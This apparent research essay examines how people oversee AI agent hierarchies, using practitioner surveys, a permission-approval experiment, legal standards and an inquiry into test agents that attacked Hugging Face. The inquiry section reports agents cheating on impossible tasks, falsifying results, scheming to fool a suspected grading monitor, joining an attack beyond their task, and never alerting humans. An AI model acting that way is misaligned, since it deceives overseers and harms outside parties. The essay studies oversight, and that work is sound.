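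Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. The participants used agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can edit files and run commands on the user's computer, often after asking for permission. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behave, but 63% had also doubted whether agents were really doing what they claimed, so at least 36% gave both answers. Almost half of the interviewees described only partial understanding or none. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the interviewees had to answer in their own words while the survey offered fixed answers. Still, the difference resembles Rozenblit and Keil's finding that students became less confident in their understanding once they had to explain how a lock works.

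The respondents were volunteers, some recruited through online forums, who described their own behaviour. Their answers are best read alongside records of what users actually do.

### What overseers see of particular decisions

A programmer with one agent is much closer to its decisions than the owner of the retail chain is to hers. Anthropic found that Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops because it has finished, it has a question, or the user has interrupted it. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

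Most practitioners learn what an agent did by checking afterwards. In the survey, 74% read through the agent's changes, 67% looked at its logs or written reasoning, and 39% had another tool or agent check the work. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Agents can also pass parts of a task to helpers called sub-agents, and another interviewee said that nobody can really perceive what these are doing or what instructions they follow.

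People who can see an agent's reasoning don't always read it. About 42% of respondents sometimes read less of the reasoning, or none of it, because they were tired, short of time or overwhelmed by the amount. An interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work said they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. The displayed reasoning may also leave out part of what produced an action, so even a patient reader may not learn why the agent acted.

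Usage data suggest that people look at fewer of an agent's decisions as they gain experience and as the work gets harder. New users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Humans had some involvement in 87% of actions on very simple tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67% of actions on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. These last two figures are probably too high, because Anthropic had its own AI model, Claude, estimate them, and staff who checked the estimates by hand found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

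### Rules of thumb in place of prediction

Nobody has asked overseers to record predictions of what their agents will do, then compared those predictions with a mechanical rule's. The available evidence is a handful of surprises that Salerno and colleagues' interviewees remembered. One approved an action, then watched the agent do something other than what they expected. Another gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. This second agent may not have exceeded its permissions, so a list of them might not have predicted what it did.

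Practitioners rely on rules that limit the damage an unpredictable agent can do. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to let an agent read files than to grant it other permissions. More than 80% were more willing to approve requests when the agent worked in an isolated environment or had clearly limited access. Two-thirds were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task. Majorities would never share sensitive data (62%) or give an agent full administrative control of a computer (56%).

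These rules are sensible because they require so little knowledge. A programmer who keeps an agent in an isolated copy of the project doesn't need to foresee which files it will damage. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes overseeing agents as allocating attention, whereas older software mainly needed commands. The practitioners' rules allocate attention by letting people ignore a request to read a file and think hard about a request to delete one.

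Another common rule, trusting an agent that has behaved well so far, gives less assurance than it seems to. By the sampling formula, a programmer who finds no faults in 300 checked actions can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in a hundred actions are faulty. Yet a third of respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and one interviewee "stopped caring" because the requests all looked alike.

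### Whether approvals and interruptions work

A permission request lets the overseer intervene before an agent acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That rate could be right if nearly all requests are harmless. To find out whether people notice the harmful ones, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the same commands past an AI classifier that automatically blocks risky actions. The published totals are enough to work out how much the commands caught by the testers overlapped with those caught by the classifier.

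| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automatic check caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of these commands, only six more than the check stopped alone. Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that came early to only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

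Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic check the default in its own product. The testers were also working on code that was not theirs, in an environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Programmers probably do better with their own files. But 48% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents believed they read requests carefully, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt that careful reading would be enough.

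People seem to engage more when asked about an agent's aims than about a single action. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole task, compared with 3% of single actions. A plan is usually easier to read than a command, and users know what they wanted. The higher rejection rate shows that users consider the plans, though not that they reject the right ones.

Experienced users also interrupt more, stopping Claude Code in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, but notes that they may simply attempt harder tasks. In about a third of interruptions, users supply missing information or correct a mistake. Another 17% happen because the agent is slow, stuck or doing too much.

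An overseer who refuses an agent's request or interrupts its work still has to know what the agent does next. One interviewee refused several requests while using an agent to find a fault in some code. The agent eventually stopped asking and tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether this approach respected the refusals. A programmer who refuses to let an agent open a password file may mean only that file, or anything that needs a password. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software let people specify which they mean.

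### What summaries of millions of records reveal

No one can read the records of millions of sessions, so AI companies use AI to summarise them. For its February 2026 analysis, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 actions that agents had performed through its public interface. Claude rated each from 1 to 10 for risk and for how independently the agent was acting. The software then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged each cluster's ratings. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, again without staff reading the conversations.

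This shows an overseer aggregate patterns that she could hardly see any other way. Anthropic learned that most actions carry little risk and that only 0.8% appear to be irreversible. It also found small clusters that people might not have thought to look for, such as agents that help to move reactive chemicals in laboratories. An overseer can use these clusters to decide where to point van Creveld's directed telescope, and would then want to read the cases themselves.

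Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from seeing the underlying records, so they could not confirm their suspicion that many of the riskiest clusters were security tests, in which no harm was possible. They also could not link separate actions on the public interface into the sequence that one agent had followed. A search, a download and a message may each be harmless alone but amount to theft in that order, and an analysis of single actions would put them in three different clusters.

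Averages hide rare cases here, as they did in the retailer's refunds. Anthropic's system also drops clusters that involve too few customers, to protect their privacy, and this removes unusual activity an overseer might want to know about. The retail chain's owner could set her own rules and keep the small clusters. A summary might well then show that one agent was refusing every refund claim from one district, if the software grouped refusals by district.

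### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to exchange messages, although the company had meant to keep them apart. Within a week they posted more than 70,000 messages and files to a shared board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test included tens of thousands of agents, close to the scale of the imagined retailer, and each had a computer security exercise to solve. Many of the exercises turned out to be impossible, and agents given one of these looked for ways to pass by cheating.

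OpenAI invited three outsiders to find out what the agents had done and why. Two worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt had argued that people with faithful AI assistants would ask them where their institutions were heading. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened when the three investigators used assistants that nobody had shown to be faithful.

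They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words or pieces of words in which AI developers measure text. Even at a million tokens each, the transcripts would hold about a billion words, and three people reading eight hours a day would need more than seven years to finish them.

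The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often directed large nested trees of sub-agents, so one hierarchy of agents was analysing another. Tracing messages to the agents that had written and read them showed who had asked whom to do what. The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They had the model search every transcript for specific kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. They read many messages and transcript passages themselves, though their AI had picked out most of the passages. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

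The AI's help was indispensable but not very reliable. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow and tended not to highlight what mattered most. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. When one attacker submitted malicious code under an innocent description, the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the episode, said the first might have made the attacker's action sound too bad, because other attackers had approved it.

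GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They judged that a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but that they could not have done the work in the time they had without it. This evidence is about the AI of 2026 and doesn't refute Greenblatt's argument, which assumed faithful and wise assistants. It does show that an investigator who must largely trust an assistant's account learns less than the volume of analysis suggests.

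#### What the investigators could establish

Random sampling helped them discover how much they were missing, which the transcripts alone would not have revealed. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of an intrusion. On their second visit they drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find who had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could find the writers for only three. OpenAI later searched harder and found six, then repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

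OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, after a simple search for every agent that had used the board. This time the investigators could attribute 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their collection. If those attributions are right, they could be 95% confident that agents in the collection wrote more than about 95% of the messages. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

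They were confident about the number of agents and messages, the models involved and the main sequence of events. They found strong evidence that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none that did.

They were less sure about motives. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and labelled 97 of them as wanting information about the program that would grade their work. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. Some other questions stayed open:

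- They did not know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July.
- They found that about 7% of the transcripts contained results that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases they saw were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out better ones.
- They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it, but could not exclude that either.

Some limits came from the terms of the inquiry. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. It did not pay the investigators, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, but they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary of the report that the investigators had not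 seen that account and did not check its claims. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would do worse things in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such questions could take weeks or months.

OpenAI's staff had intervened once before the attack. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents caused an outage in an internal system. The company investigated, paused some of its tests, repaired a weakness it had found and switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages agents had been leaving there. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were sending one another messages again. Despite the fixes, agents with impossible tasks still had a reason to look for help and could still find each other.

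### Why readable logs can leave the whole obscure

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that the behaviour of agent systems depends increasingly on interactions between agents and less on any single agent. The dangers they list include agents' messages to each other drifting beyond what humans can follow, and groups of agents acquiring abilities that none of their members has. An overseer could therefore have a complete, readable log for every agent and still not know what the system as a whole was doing.

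Investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry found that one agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a label, had directed much of the work on cheating. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and nine of 30 agents picked at random had received work that could be traced to it. Yet until their third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was the name of a stage in some project. Anyone could read the word in the messages and the agents' reasoning, but the investigators learned that it referred to an agent in charge of many others only when they connected the messages with their authors and readers.

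The logs would also have been hard to read one at a time, because the agents wrote in a compressed shorthand. METR observed that the agents often seemed to understand messages that contained too little context for a human. This may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The investigators could not understand some phrases even after finding the surrounding text.

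After reading a research paper about the exercises, the agents also wrongly concluded that a grading program would examine their transcripts for cheating, and hundreds of them spent days on ways to fool it. Each agent's reasons were clear enough from its own transcript, but none of the transcripts showed that OpenAI was not using such a program. An investigator had to know this from another source to see that the effort was pointless.

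An overseer who has all the logs can at least try to combine them. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations agree on common rules, and from open environments where no one is in charge. The retailer's owner governs her own 111,110 agents, but they also deal with the agents of farms, hauliers and banks. If a harmful pattern arises between her agents and theirs, part of the evidence is in records she has no right to see. Similarly, OpenAI could hand over its agents' transcripts, but Hugging Face had the records from the other side of the attack and finally cut the agents off on 13 July.

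### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

It would take people who know the work well to piece such records together, but some researchers expect them to lose that knowledge. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about automated industrial plants and similar systems. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and follow events less closely, so they are least prepared in the rare emergency when they have to step in.

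Experienced programmers who oversee agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Other programmers have complained in print that supervising agents is mind-numbing. In some studies, people who relied on automation lost skill or vigilance, and in experiments, people learned less when AI gave them the answers. Early measurements also found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with AI.

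The claim that overseeing agents causes a lasting loss of skill is an inference, because most of this evidence concerns people who used AI to do a task or ran older machines, not people who had supervised agents for months. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within a single session, so tedium would explain it without any lasting loss of skill. Experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often, which is some evidence against the claim, though people who dislike supervising agents may have given up before they became experienced.

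Mitchell and colleagues also infer that the damage could get worse over time, though they present this as a possibility. A tired overseer might approve a plan because it reads well. If the developer treats her approval as proof of good work and trains the next model on it, that model will produce more plans that people approve quickly, and its overseers will scrutinise them even less. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating approvals as proof of good work, because their respondents often approved requests out of habit or haste.

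One of the three opposing views that Mitchell and colleagues discuss is that the effects will be modest and temporary because users will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and the user must authorise each step while keeping track of a long plan. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt. These arguments show why adapting would be hard, but not that people will fail to do it.

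Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who think better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that an explanation may be wrong, that people seldom read explanations closely, and that no display can prevent fatigue in a long session. The Hugging Face investigators had better records than almost any overseer and still could not read them.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems are aligned. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on human ratings can't produce them if the raters are worn down. This is a good reason to keep overseers now, but it is a weaker answer to the optimistic case, where we assume the assistants are aligned and want to know what people could learn from them.

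To slow the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers regularly do the work themselves without AI, and that organisations plant known errors to see whether overseers catch them. They admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes. Practice without AI also takes up time that the agents were supposed to save. Both measures are meant to maintain skills that overseers already have. A programmer who started with agents, or an owner who never kept accounts, would have to acquire those skills first.

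## Which kinds of understanding the oversight of agent hierarchies requires

The skills an overseer should keep or acquire depend on her tasks. She has at least five: setting the system's goals and limits, noticing when something goes wrong, correcting it, judging whether the system as a whole still serves people, and answering to others for what it did. Each task requires a different mix of the four senses of understanding, so the owner of the retail chain could do one well and fail at another.

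### Five tasks and what each one needs

An owner who sets a goal needs to know what her agents will do to reach it. When the retailer's agents had orders to improve margins, they raised prices in towns with no other shop. The owner could have foreseen this by asking where margins are easiest to raise. Answering this what-if question requires almost no forecasting, but it takes the same knowledge of causes that she would need to intervene.

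Setting limits requires less knowledge than setting goals. If the owner forbids any store to charge more than 3% above the chain's average price for an item, she protects the one-shop towns without knowing which agents would have exploited them. Programmers save effort in the same way when they let an agent read files but not delete them. But a limit stops only the harms somebody thought of. For example, agents that are forbidden to raise the price of a packet of biscuits can still put fewer biscuits in it. The owner will find most such gaps by reading what agents did under the previous rules, so she also needs to know about some particular decisions.

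To notice a fault, she needs an idea of what is normal and figures detailed enough to show a departure from it. The chain's daily total could hide the agent that refuses every refund claim from one district. If each of the 200,000 daily claims has a 94% chance of success, the number granted will typically vary by about √(200,000 × 0.94 × 0.06) = 106 through luck alone, while that agent's refusals lower it by only about 94. Figures for each agent would reveal the fault. If 2,000 agents handle 100 claims each, a normal agent should grant about 94, give or take two or three. An alarm that sounds whenever an agent refuses more than 30 would almost never sound by chance, and it would catch the bad agent on the first day.

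The same alarm would miss a fault that all the agents share. If each of the 2,000 refused one extra claim a day from customers who write poor English, no single agent would look unusual, but the chain's daily total of approved claims would fall by 2,000, far too many to be chance. The owner therefore needs totals at several levels of detail. Software can store what is normal for each total, so she doesn't have to predict much herself, but somebody has to choose which totals to watch.

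The owner also has to read some individual cases, because a sensible change and a mistake can look alike in the figures. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe a hypothetical military system that reorders its priorities during an operation. It may have received new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and an observer can't tell which from the new priorities alone. The units below then change their own tasks, so a misreading spreads down the hierarchy. If the retailer's fresh-food agent halves its lettuce orders, the owner has to look at its reasons to learn whether it expects a frost or has misunderstood her instruction about waste.

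Correcting a fault depends mostly on the ability to intervene. Even the simplest intervention, stopping the system, requires some knowledge of which parts depend on which others. The owner can safely suspend one refund agent, but if she halts all 111,110 agents at three in the morning, the lorries will have no routes and the shops will have no bread. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that an automatic kill switch works only if somebody can specify in advance what should trigger it. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist.

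She can't do anything subtler than a stop without finding out why the fault arose, usually by reading some of the cases. She needs less understanding if she first tries a change in twenty stores and compares them with similar stores that didn't get it. She also doesn't have to forecast what would have happened without the change, because the other stores show roughly that. This method works badly for harms that take years to appear.

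A firm can pass all of these checks and still become one that nobody would have chosen. Suppose prices in a one-shop town rise by 10%, and a family that used to spend £60 a week there now spends £66. The shop's sales rise, and complaints stay level because people have given up complaining. To interpret these figures correctly, the owner has to know that the family can't shop anywhere else. She needs figures from outside the firm, such as how much of their income families spend on food and how many farms in the region have closed. She also needs to meet some of the people these figures describe, and to have some idea of what else could have happened, since many of those farms might have closed anyway.

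To answer for the system, a person must understand a few decisions thoroughly. When the farmer who lost his contract after thirty years asks why, the owner needs to understand his case, the rule behind it and whether other farms were treated the same way. She can learn this after he asks, if the records survive and she can follow them. The European Union's AI Act already imposes a similar duty. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, firms that use certain AI systems to make decisions about people must give those people clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role.

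| Task | Particular decisions | Prediction | Intervention | Aggregate patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and limits | Some: cases that the last rules failed to cover | Little | Much: what agents will do to meet a target | Some: where the firm stands now |
| Noticing that something is wrong | Some: random cases and odd ones | Some: what is normal | Little | Much: totals at several levels of detail |
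| Correcting it | Some: enough to find the cause | Little with a comparison group, more without one | Much: what a change will do, side effects included | Some: whether the change worked |
| Judging whether the whole serves people | Much: how it treats those it affects | Some: where it is heading over several years | Some: what else was possible | Much: including figures from outside the firm |
| Answering for it | Much: but only the disputed cases, and afterwards | Little | Some: what she could have done to prevent the harm | Some: whether others got the same treatment |

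These degrees are judgements, since nobody has measured how much of each sense of understanding an overseer needs. "Much" acquaintance means knowing a few cases well, so the owner could do all five tasks while reading a tiny share of her agents' decisions. Prediction is the sense she needs least, though it is the easiest to score. Economists' failure to foresee recessions therefore counts less against them than their having only a rough idea of how large an effect a policy will have. Executives do worse by this standard, because they forecast their own firm's growth fairly well but no study has shown that they reliably get the changes they intend.

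### What existing standards require

The best-known legal duty to help overseers understand AI is in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that firms use to manage employees. It would cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not one that orders lettuce. *Article 14* requires that overseers be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must also be able to interpret its output, override its decisions and stop it safely, and must remain aware that people tend to rely too much on machines.

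The duty does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives a European committee time to publish standards on how to comply. Firms that follow these standards will be presumed to comply with the law.

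Knowing a system's capacities and limitations means knowing roughly when it will succeed or fail. An overseer could know this about her refund agents in general without knowing about any particular refund. Article 14 therefore deals mainly with noticing and correcting faults. Its stated aim is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but it covers one system at a time, so an overseer could satisfy it for every system in the retail chain while the chain as a whole gradually departed from its intended behavior.

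Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that it suits agents even within these bounds. They argue that it assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse what it does. It also leaves a gap, because the company that supplies a system must design it for oversight and specify the measures, but the firm that uses it has only weak duties to put them into practice. The article requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats that word as still needing clear standards.

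Richard and colleagues list more demanding requirements, drawn from research on people who supervise machines. A supervisor needs to understand what the system is doing, what it will probably do next and where its competence ends. She also needs to be aware of the wider situation, to have the authority and enough time to intervene, and to have a manageable number of things to watch. They warn that approval becomes more routine as a system gets more reliable, until the system in effect makes the decisions. To counter this, they propose recording how often supervisors refuse a recommendation, and why.

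Effective oversight requires more than understanding. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues propose that an overseer must also have enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, control over her own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. The testers who approved more dangerous commands as a session went on could see each command and had the power to refuse it, but they may have lacked control over their own conduct. The head of Wells Fargo's retail bank had plenty of power and information but, according to the bank's inquiry, did not want to hear bad news. Better understanding might not have helped in either case.

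Philosophers who write about autonomous weapons and vehicles often call for "meaningful human control". Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in 2018, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant people's reasons changed. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or running the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

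Tracking doesn't require the overseer to understand anything. If the owner came to care more about small farms and the purchasing agents then kept more of them, the agents would be tracking her reasons even if she didn't know how they worked. Only tracing requires understanding, and only in one person, who could be an engineer she has never met. Later work distinguished a person's immediate reasons from her more distant ones. A self-driving car might respond to every reason to brake or change lanes and still take a fast, dangerous route when its passenger cares most about getting home safely. The retailer's agents fail in the same way when each has a sensible reason to drop a farm but together they leave the chain with three suppliers.

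### Setting the terms beforehand

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, build on these ideas to argue that much of an overseer's work has to happen before the agents act. Their example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dozens of messages an hour. If she checks every reply, the agent saves her little work. If she reviews only overall patterns, the review is too coarse to protect what she cares about, and it comes after the harm. Over a week, the agent declines many meetings, each for a good reason, such as short notice or a slot already taken. No single refusal would alert her that they fall disproportionately on students who need supervision, whom she has a duty to help.

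Their solution is a written agenda that states the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back. After each round, the person in charge inspects what happened and revises the agenda. The retailer's owner might write that food should stay affordable, that no farm should wait more than thirty days for payment, and that long relationships count in a supplier's favour. She might add that agents must ask her before they end any contract older than ten years, in which case they would have had to consult her before ending the thirty-year supplier's contract.

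This arrangement shifts much of the overseer's work from noticing faults to setting terms, which requires her to know what the terms will lead to. She doesn't have to write down every term, because many of her commitments come with her role. A research leader owes her students supervision whether or not she has written it down. But the leader in the example would probably have left out the rule about students, since she learned that she needed it only from the pattern of refusals.

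The example also weakens the claim that reviewing patterns comes too late, because she discovers the problem by reviewing a week of past refusals together. Baum and colleagues accept that both kinds of oversight are necessary. A week's delay matters little when she can still call the students back, and the refund alarm would have worked within a day. The case for setting terms beforehand is much stronger when a harm is irreversible or takes years to show.

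Baum and colleagues admit that agendas and inspection records could create only an illusion of control, since a firm could fill in the forms, satisfy its regulator and change nothing. They claim only that their approach makes this pretence easier to recognise, because an agenda that gives reasons looks different from a checklist, as does inspecting patterns across many actions from filing reports about them. The person in charge also remains answerable for harm, even if all her paperwork is in order.

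They use "answerable" to mean that an owner owes the people affected an explanation, even for a harm she could not have foreseen, because she had the chance to take precautions against harms of that kind. She may have a justification or a good excuse, so she can be answerable without being to blame. Being answerable gives her a motive to take inspection seriously, but it doesn't give her the knowledge she needs to explain what happened. She could still answer a farmer by repeating a report she doesn't understand. Baum and colleagues also require records that a person can read, and say that a million machine-readable justifications would fail this test. They conclude that firms should postpone high-risk uses of agents until systems meet such requirements, and think the evidence suggests that current systems don't.

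Their account covers one person supervising one or more agents. They set aside agents that negotiate jointly, overseers who share responsibility, and cases where an institution is in charge. The account therefore largely leaves out the retailer's dealings with the agents of farms, hauliers and banks, as well as the government of a country.

### Good results or continued participation

Some defenders of the optimistic case would say that most of the understanding listed in the table is unnecessary. They argue that if AI systems are aligned, what matters is whether people get good results, and that humans who insist on understanding and deciding will get worse ones. One of them compares human decision-making to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Aircraft passengers, for example, are safer when they leave the flying to a pilot, even though few of them know how the aircraft stays in the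 air.

But passengers can rely on results because other people count crashes, investigate them and publish what they find. A person who judges an agent hierarchy by its results needs something similar. She may be able to do without most of the understanding in the rows on noticing and correcting, since the agents can do those jobs. She still has to do the fourth task, which is to find out what happened to people from a source independent of the hierarchy and decide whether it was good.

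That decision may depend on what her assistant tells her first. One participant in the online discussion of gradual disempowerment suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that only satisfies people's preferences will not make unwise people wise. When a choice has good and bad consequences, the AI can change what people want by drawing attention to one or the other. Suppose closing the northern warehouse would make food 2% cheaper and put 300 people out of work. The owner might approve the closure if she hears mainly about prices and reject it if she hears mainly about jobs, even if everything she hears is true.

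The same participant considered the reply that developers could build assistants that give more weight to preferences people would endorse on reflection than to those they happen to have. The owner would then hear about both the prices and the jobs, and perhaps also about how she felt after the last closure. This might well improve her decisions. But the developers would have chosen which of her preferences count, so the extra wisdom would come from them, and an assistant that tries to make its user wiser is also steering her.

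Kulveit and colleagues take the opposite view, that people have to keep taking part throughout the economy, culture and the state, mainly because participation gives them influence that understanding alone does not. Somebody who packs the lettuces, for example, can refuse to pack them. On this view, an overseer who understands every entry in the table may still be powerless, like the English aristocrats who watched the new industrial wealth go to others.

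People cannot participate in every decision of a hierarchy that makes eleven million a day, but they can participate in the rare and important ones. If the chain has 3,000 suppliers and ends 300 contracts a year, a human buyer would have about one termination to consider each working day. The buyer would learn the trade by doing it and would see the chain dropping small farms one after another. Human review would slow these decisions somewhat, and a competitor without human buyers might undercut the chain. The arrangement would also fail if the buyer merely signed what the agents proposed.

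### The argument from precedent

Defenders of the optimistic case can point out that leaders have never understood very large systems in detail. In the same online discussion, a co-author of the paper on gradual disempowerment admitted to having very little sense of what their own stocks were doing, and had the impression that many chief executives don't understand most of what goes on in their companies. A critic agreed, but argued that there is no massive gap between what shareholders want and what companies do, since people are happy to buy shares. The critic expected AI-run companies to serve their owners in much the same way.

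The studies of executives support the first half of this exchange, and millions of people's willingness to buy shares is fair evidence for the second. But serving shareholders is an unusually easy goal to check. A shareholder mainly wants one number to rise, and auditors and markets track it for her. She can also spread her risk. If she divides her savings equally among 500 firms and an unnoticed fraud ruins one, she loses 0.2%. A town that depends on one shop, or a country that depends on one government, can't spread its risk.

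A participant in a related discussion added that a company's share price can rise while the company harms its shareholders. It may poison the town where a shareholder lives, exploit her as a customer or destroy another company whose shares she owns. So the precedent supports delegation best where the goal is simple and somebody independent measures it, and less well where the goal is for a whole system to serve people.

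When leaders understood so little, staff who understood their own part of the work helped protect people, because they could refuse an order or report a wrong. Suppose 5,000 employees know about a fraud, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling an outsider within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them tells is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or 99.3%. But a hundred thousand agents built on one model may all decide alike, and if that model tends to stay silent, adding more agents won't help.

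Staff also bring knowledge that nobody has to write down. An experienced employee may know without being told that a supplier of thirty years deserves a telephone call. Baum and colleagues observe that a manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters, and can correct him in conversation if he doesn't. AI agents have learned a great deal about the customs of a trade from human writing and can often explain them well. But a manager has less assurance that an agent will act in line with its explanation, or that a conversation will change its behavior.

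Change was also slow. Wells Fargo's sales practices lasted at least fourteen years, which was shameful but gave a newspaper, a city and several regulators time to act. If a tenth of a firm's employees leave each year, nine in ten still remember how things worked a year ago. But an update to the underlying model can change the behavior of every agent in a chain overnight. The owner can slow this down somewhat by introducing updates in a few stores first, if her competitors leave her time.

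Rivals also helped keep firms in check. Traders at other firms exposed JPMorgan's bets, and customers who can go elsewhere limit how badly a firm can treat them. This protection weakens if the rivals' agents use the same model and so miss the same problems, and people in towns with only one shop never had it.

Agents could help courts in one respect, because complete logs are better evidence than bank clerks' memories. But agents can also make it harder to determine who is responsible. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem, in which the model's developer, the agent's maker and the firm using it each control only part of what happened. Baum and colleagues reply that several parties can each be fully answerable for one harm. Even so, courts are slow. Los Angeles sued Wells Fargo about sixteen months after a newspaper reported the pressure on branch staff. In the same length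 of time, the retailer's agents would make more than five billion decisions.

Leaders and the public could also check a firm or a government against statistics that outsiders collect, such as surveys of prices, wages and unemployment. Such surveys remain possible as long as statisticians can reach actual households. They are less useful if the firm's agents fill in the forms, since an error inside the firm could then appear in the outside figures too.

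Defenders of the optimistic case can fairly reply that aligned agents, like human staff, could also refuse to take part in wrongdoing and report it. They might do so more honestly than people, who fear for their jobs, and they can attach the full record to a complaint. A developer can also test an agent on a thousand staged frauds, which nobody could do with an accountant, though the agent may recognise that it is in a test. If agents built on one model all decide alike, a model that reports wrongdoing will report it wherever it is used. A hierarchy of honest agents at Wells Fargo could have told the directors about the false accounts in 2002.

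The agents of 2026 don't yet behave like this. In the attack on Hugging Face, a few agents considered alerting a human, but none did. This doesn't refute an argument about aligned agents, but some difficulties would remain even if the agents were aligned. If each of the retailer's 111,110 agents raised one concern every eighteen months, the owner would receive about 200 a day, which is as many as she can read. Other agents would have to sort the concerns for her, and she would depend on their judgement of what matters.

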